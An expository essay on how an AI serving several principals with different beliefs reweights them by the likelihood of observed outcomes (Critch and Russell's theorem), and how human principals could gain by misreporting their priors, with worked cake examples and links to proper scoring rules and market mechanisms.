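# Gaming an AI that favours principals whose forecasts come true: misreported beliefs and steered outcomes

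## An AI that gives more weight to principals whose forecasts come true

An AI system can act for more than one party, and research on such systems calls each party a principal. A family might share a team of household robots, several companies might share a security system, and two states might jointly run one powerful AI instead of racing to build their own. Principals want different things, so the AI has to trade off their interests. The usual method is to give each principal a priority weight, a number that multiplies that principal's expected utility (how well the principal expects to do, on its own scale of value). The AI adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this method for principals who hold the same beliefs.

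Principals often hold different beliefs, and fixed weights then prevent trades that would benefit them. Each principal would give up influence in situations it considers unlikely in return for more influence in situations it considers likely, so two principals who disagree about which situations are likely can both gain by trading. An AI that carries out these trades ends up favouring the principals whose forecasts come true. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that an AI must behave this way to capture all such gains. But once forecasts determine influence, principals have a reason to misreport their forecasts or interfere with the events they are forecasting.

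### Alice, Bob and the cake

The standard example comes from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017). Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to see a cake and divide it. It can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half for them to share. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each knows the other's opinion.

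Halving the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose they instead bet on the colour, so that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob, with the colours reversed, also expects 27. Before the robot looks, both prefer this plan to an even split. Their expectations add up to 54, although no division of the cake yields more than 40 in total. This is possible only because at least one of them is wrong about the colour.

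It is also ex ante Pareto optimal, which means that no other plan would be better for one principal without being worse for another, when each judges by its own beliefs before the AI acts. An AI with fixed priority weights cannot carry out this plan. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving everything to Alice scores 30r, halving scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the cake's colour, so the robot always gives Alice the cake if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and halves it if r is in between. At r = 1/3, halving and giving Bob everything score the same, so the robot could let the colour decide between them. Critch and Russell find that this does not help, since Alice can then expect 20 at most. The same limit applies to Bob at r = 2/3.

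For both to get 27, the weights have to change when the robot sees the colour. The correct rule, called the likelihood rule here, multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the robot then observed. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now holds 90% of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so she gets the cake.

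The rule does not turn every disagreement into a bet. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake would raise Alice's weight to 0.6, and the robot would still cut the cake in half. Both would prefer this, since winner-takes-all would be worth only 18 to each. The outcome also depends on the starting weights. The robot has three options for each of two colours, so there are nine plans without randomisation, five of which are Pareto optimal under the original 90% beliefs.

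| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/19 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | halve | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | all to Alice | halve | 29 | 18 |
| above 18/19 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The table does not include halving regardless of colour, which is worth 20 to each principal. Its top and bottom rows show how little Pareto optimality requires. A robot that ignores Alice is Pareto optimal, because any improvement for her would leave Bob worse off. Which row the principals end up in depends on how they bargain over the starting weights, which the theorem does not address.

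### The theorem

In the general case, the AI acts over a fixed number of steps. At step i it receives an observation o_i and chooses an action a_i. Its policy π gives an action, or a set of probabilities for choosing among actions, for every possible history of observations and past actions. Each principal j has a model of the world, which covers the possible states, how the AI's actions change them and what the AI would observe in each. Each also has a utility function U_j over the whole course of events. Together, the model and utility function form a partially observable Markov decision process. The principals' models can differ in any way, provided they agree on what the AI can do, what it can observe and how many steps there are.

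The theorem is that a policy is ex ante Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w_j such that, at each step, the policy chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_j \; w_j \; P_j\big(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big) \; E_j\big[U_j \mid \text{history},\, a_i\big]$$

The sum runs over the principals. The first factor, w_j, is principal j's starting weight, which stays fixed. The last factor is the utility that principal j would expect if the AI took action a_i now and kept to its policy afterwards, given everything the AI has seen so far. The AI calculates this expectation using principal j's own beliefs, rather than a single forecast that blends the beliefs of all the principals.

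The middle factor applies the likelihood rule. It is the probability that principal j's prior assigned to all the observations so far, o_≤i, given the AI's earlier actions, a_<i. A principal's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns, before the AI starts, to what the AI will observe given the AI's actions. The product of the first two factors is the principal's current priority weight. Only the ratios between these products matter, so it isn't a problem that they all shrink as observations accumulate.

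The "do" is notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It marks the AI's actions as interventions, set from outside, so that they don't count as evidence. Suppose the robot has given Alice the cake, and a second step follows. Everybody knows that under the policy Alice gets the cake only if it is red. Without the "do", the formula would use the probability of red given that she got it, which is 1 according to both Alice and Bob, so the colour would not change their relative weights. With the "do", it uses the probability of red if someone had fixed the robot's action in advance, which is still 90% according to Alice and 10% according to Bob. Principals therefore gain weight by predicting how the world responds to the AI, but not by predicting the AI's choices.

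The equivalence needs two small qualifications. First, Critch and Russell allow a starting weight of zero, but an AI that gives Alice no weight might forgo something that she wants and Bob does not care about, which is not Pareto optimal on their definition. Requiring strictly positive weights prevents this. Second, a Pareto optimal policy needs to satisfy the condition only at histories it can lead to, because what it would do after an action it never takes does not affect anyone's expectations.

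### Why the theorem holds

The proof has three steps, none of them hard. Critch and Russell say the result uses only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra.

Each policy gives one expected utility for Alice and one for Bob, so it corresponds to a point on a graph with Alice's expectation on one axis and Bob's on the other. The AI can also flip a coin at the outset to choose between two policies, then follow the chosen one throughout. By varying the bias of the coin, it can reach every point on the straight line between the two policies. The achievable points therefore form a convex set, one without dents or holes, and because the problem is finite, the set is a polygon. In the cake example, the five rows of the table are the corners along its outer edge. Any Pareto optimal point lies on that edge, and a straight line can touch the polygon there without cutting into it. The slope of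 that line determines the weights for which the point maximises w_1 × (Alice's expectation) + w_2 × (Bob's expectation). Conversely, any policy that maximises such a sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, because raising one principal's expectation without lowering the other's would increase the sum.

We can recast this as a single decision problem that begins with a coin toss, B, which the AI never sees. With probability w_1 the coin comes up 1, and then the world works as Alice believes and outcomes are scored by Alice's utility. With probability w_2 it comes up 2, and then the world works as Bob believes and outcomes are scored by Bob's utility. The AI's expected utility is w_1 × (Alice's expectation) + w_2 × (Bob's expectation), the same sum as in the first step. So the Pareto optimal policies for two principals are the optimal policies for one imaginary decision-maker who is unsure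 about B.

The last step is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In a problem with a single decision-maker, the best policy takes the action at each step that maximises expected utility given the history so far. In the mixture problem, that means weighting Alice's and Bob's prospects by the current probabilities of B = 1 and B = 2. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(B = j \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; w_j \; P_j\big(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)$$

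where ∝ means "is proportional to". The full probability of a history also includes the chance that the policy would choose those actions, but this chance is the same whichever way the coin fell, so it drops out. Putting these probabilities into the expected utility gives the formula in the theorem.

The AI therefore calculates as if it were learning about the coin. After a red cake, it behaves as if it were 90% sure of living in Alice's world, where Alice's utility is the one to pursue. But there is no coin, and Critch calls B a fiction that links how the world works with whose interests deserve to count, two things that should not be linked. The colour of the cake doesn't make Alice more deserving. She gets more weight after a red cake because she and Bob both preferred, beforehand, a plan under which she would.

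Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which Alice and Bob share a prior. Every observation then multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. With equal weights, and both of them 90% sure of red, the robot halves the cake whatever it sees. Bob would refuse a bet on the colour, because it would now be worth 27 to Alice and 3 to him.

### Weights over many observations

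A single cake changes the ratio of the weights by a factor of nine, and a long run of observations can change it much more. Suppose the robot looks at twenty cakes, with Alice and Bob each applying their original odds to every cake independently, and twelve turn out red and eight green. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine and each green cake divides it by nine, so the ratio shifts in Alice's favour by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Alice was badly overconfident, since she forecast 90% red and only 60% of the cakes were red, but she still gets practically all the influence because she was less wrong than Bob.

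Economists had already found this mechanism in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies in which consumers disagree about what will happen. In any Pareto optimal allocation, a consumer's beliefs and patience alone determine whether their share of consumption lasts in the long run or shrinks to nothing. According to QuantEcon's lecture notes, *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a likelihood ratio, the quantity that reached 6,561 above, drives this result.

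Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent to observe how the principals' weights change. They used FrozenLake, a simple test environment in which an agent crosses a grid of squares towards a goal, and put two kinds of goal on the grid. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice is slippery, so that with probability 0.2 a move fails and the agent lands on some other neighbouring square. The agent planned for the mixture problem with an approximate method that computed good actions for a sample of 331 possible beliefs about the hidden coin.

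In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner, but by frame 9, after eight successful moves in a row, it had turned downwards and went to goal 1. The turn reflects a shift in the principals' weights. Principal 1 gave each success a probability of 1 and Principal 2 gave it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1.25, and eight multiplied it by about six. In the second run the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Principal 1 had called that impossible, so its weight dropped to zero, and under the likelihood rule nothing can bring a zero weight back. The rule therefore penalised overconfidence much more than caution, since each success in the first run had reduced Principal 2's weight relative to Principal 1's by only a fifth.

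Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal expected at each point on the two paths, since a principal that expects nothing more from the AI may be tempted to stop cooperating. From each point they ran 100 simulations using that principal's own model of the world and averaged the rewards. Principal 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then fell sharply. Principal 1's collapsed at the first slip. The experiment illustrates the theorem, but two runs on a toy grid hardly test it. The researchers also wrote both principals' beliefs into the program, so neither principal could misstate them.

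### What the principals must know about each other

Critch and Russell's theorem makes the strong assumption that the principals' priors are common knowledge, meaning that Alice knows what Bob believes, Bob knows that she knows it, and so on without end. It also assumes that the principals have finished learning from each other, so that each has heard the other's view and does not want to change their own. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical, but they add in a footnote that a weaker one would be enough. The principals would only need to have a persistent disagreement that the AI cannot mediate.

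The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior, and whose current opinions are common knowledge, cannot disagree. Alice and Bob's disagreement is common knowledge, so they must have started from different priors. If Alice were confident that the cake was red only because she had glimpsed it through the kitchen door, Bob would change his mind on learning this. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch defended the idea of different priors on the grounds that people differ in their genes, culture and education before they meet. He was much less comfortable with the idea that a disagreement could be common knowledge. Two people may argue about whether a loss of privacy would distress users and think they have pinned down their dispute, when they never settled what counts as distress. In his experience, longer conversation always turns up some such confusion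 or missing information. He rated common knowledge in real situations at perhaps 0.3 on a scale where Aumann's theorem requires 1.

The assumption that everyone knows everyone's prior hides a practical problem for an AI with real principals. Under this assumption, a false report is pointless because the others would recognise it as false. Without it, the AI has to get the priors from somewhere, most obviously by asking the principals, and it then applies the likelihood rule to whatever they say. The theorem guarantees a plan that is Pareto optimal for the beliefs the AI is given. If those are not the principals' real beliefs, the theorem does not guarantee that the plan is Pareto optimal for the principals.

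Critch recognised this problem in his 2017 paper, which ends with six unsolved problems in what he judged to be increasing order of difficulty. The fifth is incentive compatibility, which a rule has if reporting honestly is each participant's best choice under it. He gave two examples of how honesty might fail. Alice could exaggerate how well she would do without any agreement, so that Bob concedes her a higher starting weight. Principals might also misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the AI's decisions affect them. In the third problem, which is related, Bob has seen something that Alice has not, and she might trade away some of her weight to learn it. Critch had no efficient procedure for such a trade. He suggested starting on the fifth problem with the economic literature on incentive compatibility, and he has never presented the theorem as advice to adopt the rule.

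### Scoring a forecast

Weather forecasters worked on a simpler version of the honesty problem long before shared AI systems existed. Weather services wanted to grade forecasts, and forecasters learned to tailor their forecasts to get better grades. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. He proposed a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything except their honest probability.

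A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and the actual outcome and returns a number. Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), treat the number as a reward. Most recent work, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), treats it as a penalty. This section does the same, so lower is better. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting her true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a higher expected penalty.

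The two best-known scoring rules, the Brier score and the log score, are strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the reported probability and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − y)². (Brier's version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the figure.) The log score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave 0.9 to red gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the cake is red and 0.81 if it is green. With natural logarithms, her log scores are 0.105 and 2.303.

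Suppose Alice, who is 90% sure of red, considers three reports. The table shows her expected penalty for each, with the absolute error, |p − y|, included for comparison.

| Reported chance of red | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.130 | 0.441 | 0.340 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.180 |
| 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.108 |

Under the Brier and log scores, Alice does best by reporting her true belief. Under the absolute error, she does better by exaggerating and best by claiming certainty, so that rule is not proper. If her true belief is q, her expected Brier penalty for reporting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so she minimises her expected penalty by reporting q.

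The likelihood rule multiplies a principal's weight by the probability that the principal gave to the outcome, which is the same as subtracting the log score from the logarithm of the weight. A principal that cared only about the expected logarithm of its own weight, before any rescaling, would therefore do best to report its true prior. But Alice cares about cake, and how much she gets depends on whether her share of the total weight ends up above 2/3, below 1/3 or in between.

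## When misreporting a prior pays

Whether a principal gains by misreporting its prior, and in which direction, depends on what it wants the weight for. If it wants as much weight as possible, it should claim to be certain. If it wants a large share of the total, it should usually exaggerate its confidence when it starts with little weight and understate it when it starts with a lot. When Alice starts with half the weight and wants cake, she does best by hiding most of her confidence that the cake is red.

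These results assume that the AI takes reports at face value and that each principal can roughly guess what the other will report. Figures without a named source are original calculations from the likelihood rule.

### Claiming certainty to gain weight

Suppose a principal is 70% sure the cake will be red and wants the highest expected weight before any rescaling. If it reports honestly, the rule multiplies its weight by 0.7 with probability 0.7 and by 0.3 with probability 0.3, for an average multiplier of 0.58. If it claims to be certain of red, the rule multiplies its weight by 1 with probability 0.7 and by 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.70. If it reports a chance q of red, the average is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q.

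Expected weight is a linear function of the report, so the best report lies at one end of the range, and the score is not proper. A principal that thinks red is more likely than green maximises its expected weight by reporting 100% for red. With more than two colours, it does so by putting everything on the most likely one. As the last section explained, a principal that cares about the expected logarithm of its weight reports honestly, but one that cares about expected weight accepts a 30% chance of losing all its weight if the average is higher.

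Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, found the same incentive in algorithms that pool experts' forecasts. A standard algorithm gives each expert a weight and, after each outcome, multiplies it by 1 − η|p − r|, where p is the expert's forecast, r is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and η is a learning rate below one half. This multiplier rises linearly with the probability the expert gave to the outcome, and with η = 1 it would be the likelihood rule.

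In their example, one expert thinks an event has a 49% chance and another is sure it will happen. The average of their beliefs would favour the event. But the first expert reports 0% to gain more weight in the algorithm, the second reports 100%, and the result is a tie. Roughgarden and Schrijvers remove the incentive to misreport by basing the weights on a proper scoring rule, an approach the next section examines.

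### Seeking a larger share of the weight

Expected weight is an odd thing to want, because only the ratio between the weights affects what the AI does. A principal that does not yet know which decisions the AI will face might prefer to maximise its expected share of the total. Let the starting weights w_1 and w_2 add up to 1. Let p(o) be the probability that principal 1 really gives to outcome o, and let q_1(o) and q_2(o) be the probabilities that the two principals report. After outcome o, principal 1's share is

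$$\frac{w_1 q_1(o)}{w_1 q_1(o) + w_2 q_2(o)}$$

Moving some reported probability from green to red raises this share if the cake is red and lowers it if the cake is green. At the best report these effects cancel, unless the best report is 0% or 100%. In symbols, p(o) w_1 w_2 q_2(o) / (w_1 q_1(o) + w_2 q_2(o))² has to be the same for every outcome, so

$$w_1 q_1(o) + w_2 q_2(o) \;\propto\; \sqrt{p(o)\, q_2(o)}$$

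The left side is the weighted average of the two reports. The right side is the geometric mean of principal 1's belief and principal 2's report, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Principal 1 should choose the report that makes the two sides equal.

If principal 1 believes 70% and principal 2 reports 50%, the midpoint in log-odds is about 60.4%. To move the average there, a principal with little weight has to exaggerate its belief, while one with nearly all the weight has to understate it, because the average is almost equal to its own report.

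| Starting weight | Best report for a true belief of 70% | Expected share if honest | Expected share with best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| 35% | 80% | 37.4% | 37.7% |
| 52% | 70% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 95% | 61% | 95.0% | 95.2% |

When a principal's starting weight is below about 21%, the formula gives an optimal report above 100%, so the principal does best to claim certainty. An honest report is best only at a starting weight of about 52%. Most of the gains from misreporting are small, but the principal with the smallest starting weight in the table increases its expected share by a sixth.

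A small principal may even do best by backing the outcome it considers less likely. Suppose it holds 5% of the weight and believes there is a 70% chance of red, as before, but the other principal reports 90%. If the cake is red, the other principal will have so much weight that the small one can gain little. If it is green, the other principal loses nine-tenths of its weight, and the small one can take a large share. Claiming to be certain of green gives the small principal an expected share of 10.3%, compared with 6.8% for honesty. Forecasting contests create a similar incentive. *Learning from Experts*, a survey by Valsecchi (2008), describes Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of a contest in which the closest forecasters split a prize. Contestants lean too far towards their private information, because fewer rivals share the prize when the truth is far from what everyone expected.

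### What happens when both principals seek a larger share

*A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, by Feldman, Lai and Zhang, solves the same mathematical problem for users sharing a computing cluster. Each user divides a fixed budget into bids on the machines and gets a share of each machine equal to their share of the bids on it. If we read machines as outcomes, budgets as starting weights and the value of a machine as the probability of an outcome, a user's best bids are a principal's best report. The method also covers more than two outcomes. The principal ranks outcomes by the ratio of its own belief to the other principal's weighted report, and reports zero for the lowest-ranked ones.

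They also found that when two users with opposite preferences both bid strategically, honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither user can gain by changing only their own bids. So if Alice and Bob started with equal weights and wanted a share of the weight instead of cake, both could report honestly and neither would have reason to change. Each would expect a share of 82%.

But once each side's confidence exceeds about 85%, Feldman and colleagues find further, lopsided equilibria. In one, with Alice and Bob each 90% confident, Alice reports a 99% chance of red and Bob reports 54%, though he believes it is 10%. Alice has put so little on green that Bob's 46% is enough to win him nearly all the weight if green comes up, and he uses the rest of his probability to compete for red. He expects a 92% share and she expects 58%. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium here, but nothing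 guarantees that the principals will settle on it.

Strategic reports can raise the total. Feldman and colleagues simulated between 5 and 250 users bidding on 100 machines. Users who repeatedly adjusted their bids to suit themselves reached about 90% of the highest possible total value. Their total was roughly 50% higher than under honest reporting, which corresponds to bidding in proportion to true values, when preferences were independent, and roughly 30% higher when preferences were correlated. The total is highest when each machine goes entirely to the user who values it most, and strategic users come closer to this because they concentrate on machines that they value more than others do. Their results were somewhat less equal.

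Racetrack betting shows why small and large principals behave differently. In a parimutuel pool, the track takes a fee from the total staked, and those who backed the winner divide the rest in proportion to their stakes. *High-Roller Impact* (Bayraktar and Munk, 2016) models a crowd of bettors, each too small to move the odds, and one large bettor. A small bettor stakes everything on one horse if the odds look good enough after the fee, and otherwise stakes nothing. The large bettor limits her stake because every extra unit worsens her own odds. Suppose the crowd has put 100 on each of two horses, the fee is 10% and she is 70% sure of the first horse. She should stake about 30 on it, even if she has thousands. The formula for her stake, which Bayraktar and Munk credit to Isaacs, contains the same kind of square root as the best report above.

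A bettor can hold back some of her money, but a principal has to spread all its weight over the outcomes, because the probabilities it reports must add up to 1. It can still make a smaller bet by moving its report towards the other principal's, or a larger one by exaggerating their disagreement. If the reports are identical, both weights change by the same factor, so there is no bet.

*Optimal Reporting of Predictions* (Bayarri and Degroot, 1989) considers experts whose utility depends on their updated weight. It identifies the only utility functions for which an honest report is always optimal, whatever the others report. One is the logarithm of the ratio between a principal's weight and everyone else's. The principal's report affects this utility only through log q_1(o), which is the log score with its sign reversed. But a principal with this utility would avoid risk while it held less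 than half the weight and seek risk once it held more. It would also have to value weight equally whatever the cake's colour. An AI's designers cannot count on principals having such preferences.

### Dividing something with diminishing returns

A principal's incentive to exaggerate weakens if each extra unit it receives is worth less than the last. Suppose the robot can cut the cake in any proportion and each principal's utility is the logarithm of the amount it gets. The robot's best division then gives each principal a share of the cake equal to its share of the total weight, so a principal wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its share. If a principal's own weight is negligible, its report barely affects the total, and the logarithm of its share is approximately log w_1 + log q_1(o) − log q_2(o). Only log q_1(o) depends on its report, and reporting honestly maximises the expected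 value of that term.

The more weight a principal starts with, the more it should understate its belief. Against an opponent who reports 50%, a principal that believes 70% should report 69% if it starts with 5% of the weight, 64% with half, and 61% with 95%. It gains little by understating. With half the weight, an honest report is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 51.1% of the cake, and the best report is worth 51.4%.

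Research on markets gives a general limit on the gain from misreporting. This division of the cake is the same as the outcome of a Fisher market, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for goods, when the buyers have Cobb-Douglas preferences. According to *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016), earlier work had shown that misreporting preferences in such a market multiplies a buyer's utility by at most about 1.44. For a principal with logarithmic utility, the equivalent limit applies to the guaranteed amount of cake it would accept in place of its gamble. The same paper also shows that the gain can be unlimited if participants bring goods to trade instead of money, since their reports then affect the value of what they bring. The limit therefore holds for an AI only if the principals' starting weights do not depend on their reports.

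### Misreporting in the cake example

In the original example the robot can only halve the cake or give it all to one person, so small changes in weight often make no difference, but a few make a large one. Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, and Bob honestly reports a 10% chance of red. If the cake is red, Bob's weight falls to 0.05. Alice gets the whole cake if her weight is more than twice his, so she only needs to have reported more than 20% for red. If the cake is green, Bob's weight falls to 0.45. Alice gets half the cake if her weight is more than half of his, so she needs to have reported more than 45% for green.

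| Alice's reported chance of red | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 55% | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 20% to 55% | all to Alice | halve | 29 | 18 |
| 5% to 20% | halve | halve | 20 | 20 |
| below 5% | all to Bob | halve | 2 | 21 |

The expectations use the true 90% beliefs. If Alice reports anything between 20% and 55%, she still gets the whole cake when it is red, and also gets half of it when it is green. In expectation, she gains 2 and Bob loses 9. Had both been honest, the robot would have chosen this plan only if Alice had bargained for between 9/11 and 18/19 of the starting weight. The plan is still ex ante Pareto optimal for their true beliefs, so her lie transfers value from Bob to her without wasting any.

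With less weight, Alice might need to exaggerate. Suppose she starts with 17.5% and Bob is honest. If she reports her true 90%, a red cake raises her share to 65.6%, just short of the two-thirds she needs to get the whole cake, so the robot splits the cake in half and her expected utility is 18. If she reports 100%, a red cake raises her share to 68.0%, she gets all of it, and her expected utility rises to 27. Exaggerating works only in narrow ranges just below the weights at which an honest report would have been enough.

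Bob can also misreport, and waste appears when both do. The next table gives Alice's expected utility first and Bob's second, again with equal starting weights.

| | Bob reports 10% red (honest) | Bob reports 50% red |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% red (honest) | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% red | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whichever of the two reports Bob chooses, Alice does better by reporting 50%, and the same is true for Bob. If both do so, the robot sees no disagreement to bet on, so their weights never change, it always halves the cake, and each gets 20 instead of 27. The principals then gain nothing from the likelihood rule over fixed weights.

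No other report helps Alice once Bob reports 50%, as long as the robot halves the cake in a tie. She would have to report more than 100%, twice Bob's figure, to be sure of getting a whole red cake. If she reports exactly 100%, she has two-thirds of the weight after a red cake, which produces a tie, and Critch and Russell's theorem allows the robot to break it either way. She expects only 18 if the robot halves the cake, but 27 if it gives her the whole cake, in which case she should report 100%. Alice and Bob can avoid this complication by each reporting 45% for their own favourite colour. The robot then halves the cake whatever its colour, and neither can do better by changing their report.

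If the robot halves the cake in a tie, every equilibrium in fixed reports leads to an even split. Either principal can secure 20 by copying the other's report, and only the even split and the original bet give both of them that much. Bob has to report at least a one-third chance of red to stop Alice from taking the plan worth 29, and Alice has to report at least a one-third chance of green for the same reason. After a red cake, her weight is then at most twice Bob's, and exactly twice is a tie. The bet survives only if the robot gives away the whole cake in ties and both principals report exactly two-thirds for their own colour.

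Alice does not need to know Bob's report precisely to benefit from misreporting. If she reports 50%, she expects 29 when he reports less than a 25% chance of red, and at least 20 for almost any other report. She would do better by reporting honestly only if his report fell between 25% and 45%, where she would expect 27 instead of 20.

Anthropelos and Kardaras (2014), in *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games*, found similar behaviour in a model of financial contracts. A few institutions with different beliefs agree to share risks by an efficient formula that uses whatever beliefs they report. Each institution is averse to risk in a standard way (constant absolute risk aversion). It does best to report its true belief only if it has nothing to gain from trading. Otherwise it understates the probability of outcomes in which the contract pays it well and overstates the probability of those in which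 it does badly. Alice does the same when she understates the chance of red.

Misreporting in their model also reduces trade. As two institutions become nearly indifferent to risk, their contracts shrink to half the efficient size. The total benefit falls, although an institution that tolerates risk much better than its partner is better off than under honest reporting. These effects go in the same direction as in the cake example, but their size may differ for an AI because the contracts include cash payments at market prices and priority weights do not.

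### How a false prior loses weight

A false prior has a cost that grows with the number of observations. If a principal believes p and reports q, it should expect each observation to lower the logarithm of its weight, compared with honest reporting, by

$$\sum_o p(o) \log \frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Reporting 99% for a true 70% gives a divergence of about 0.78 nats per observation, which is like multiplying the weight by 0.46 each time. After ten observations, the factor is about 1/2,400. Claiming certainty is worse still, because a single green cake permanently reduces the weight to zero.

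Understating a belief loses a principal much less weight. A principal that believes 70% and reports 61% loses about 0.018 nats per observation, so it would take about 39 observations to lose half its weight at that rate. Alice loses 0.37 nats per cake if she reports 50% when she believes 90%. But she still expects the logarithm of the ratio between her weight and Bob's to rise by 1.39 per cake if Bob is honest, compared with 1.76 if she also reported honestly. The loss from lying therefore does little to deter a principal that thinks its opponent is badly wrong.

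Even large exaggerations can benefit a principal for a while, because it may care more about its expected share than about the logarithm of its weight. The table uses the earlier example of a principal that starts with 5% of the weight and believes 70%, against an opponent who reports 50%. It compares the principal's expected final share if it reports 70% or 99% for every cake, assuming the colours are independent.

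| Number of cakes | Expected share if it reports 70% | Expected share if it reports 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 15.7% | 6.9% |

The exaggerated report does better for up to five cakes and worse from the sixth onwards. Its advantage comes almost entirely from runs with no green cakes. With five cakes, there is a 17% chance that all are red, which leaves the principal with 62% of the weight. In nearly every other case, the principal ends up with less than 2%. This makes exaggeration most attractive when there will be few observations, or when the AI will make its most important decisions early and later losses of weight matter little.

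A principal can also lose less by lying selectively. The likelihood rule uses a prior over whole sequences of observations, so a principal can misstate the probabilities for the first cake and report honestly about all the others. The lie then counts against it only once. To do this, the principal has to know in advance which observations will come before the decisions it cares about.

In a model by Prendergast and Stole that Valsecchi summarises, people who want to look like good forecasters change in a similar way over time. At first they overreact to new information, because able forecasters have more precise information and so respond to it more strongly. Later they become too reluctant to respond, since a large change would suggest that their earlier forecasts were wrong. Their early exaggeration resembles that of a small principal, but their later caution has a different cause, because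 the likelihood rule rewards accuracy and does not penalise changes of mind.

Misreporting can also lead the AI to serve the principal badly, because the AI uses the same reported beliefs to judge which actions would benefit that principal. If the principal who thought the ice was slippery in Desai and colleagues' FrozenLake experiment had claimed it was solid, that principal would have kept more weight whenever a move succeeded, but the agent would have planned that principal's route as though slipping were impossible. Alice does not run this risk, because the colour of the cake does not affect how much either principal enjoys it. A principal risks least by lying about events that matter to the principals only as something to bet on.

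## Weight updates based on proper scoring rules

The likelihood rule gives principals a reason to misreport because an honest report does not, in general, maximise their expected weight. The main remedy still rewards accuracy, but bases each principal's new weight on a proper scoring rule, so that an honest report maximises expected weight. This works for principals that want weight, but not for Alice, who wants cake, unless the robot also changes how it uses the weights.

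The remedy comes from online learning, the study of how a program should use forecasts from several experts when outcomes arrive one at a time. The experts correspond to principals, and the program, called the learner, corresponds to the AI. The learner's only purpose is to obtain accurate forecasts, whereas the AI is supposed to serve the principals who make them.

### Replacing the multiplier

Roughgarden and Schrijvers repair the algorithm they criticised by squaring the error, which changes the multiplier from 1 − η|p − r| to 1 − η(p − r)². The expected multiplier is then 1 minus η times the expected Brier penalty. The expert in their example, who believes 49%, has an expected penalty of 0.25 if she reports 49% and 0.49 if she reports 0%, so she now does best by reporting honestly.

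They also proved more generally that if experts want to maximise their expected weight, a multiplier makes honesty optimal exactly when it is a proper scoring rule. The multiplier must stay positive, which rules out the log score in its usual form because that score has no upper limit. Collusion doesn't help, because a group's expected weight is the sum of its members' expected weights, and each member's is highest when that member is honest.

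The repair works less well if the learner itself is judged by absolute error, as the news site FiveThirtyEight judged pollsters. The standard deterministic algorithm makes at most about twice the best expert's total error when the experts are honest, but it can make four times the best expert's error when they are strategic. Suppose one expert always reports 0%, another always reports 100%, and the learner guesses wrong every time. One of the experts is wrong at most half the time. If that expert's true belief was close to 50% whenever the report was wrong, and certain whenever the report was right, the expert's true error is only about a quarter of the learner's.

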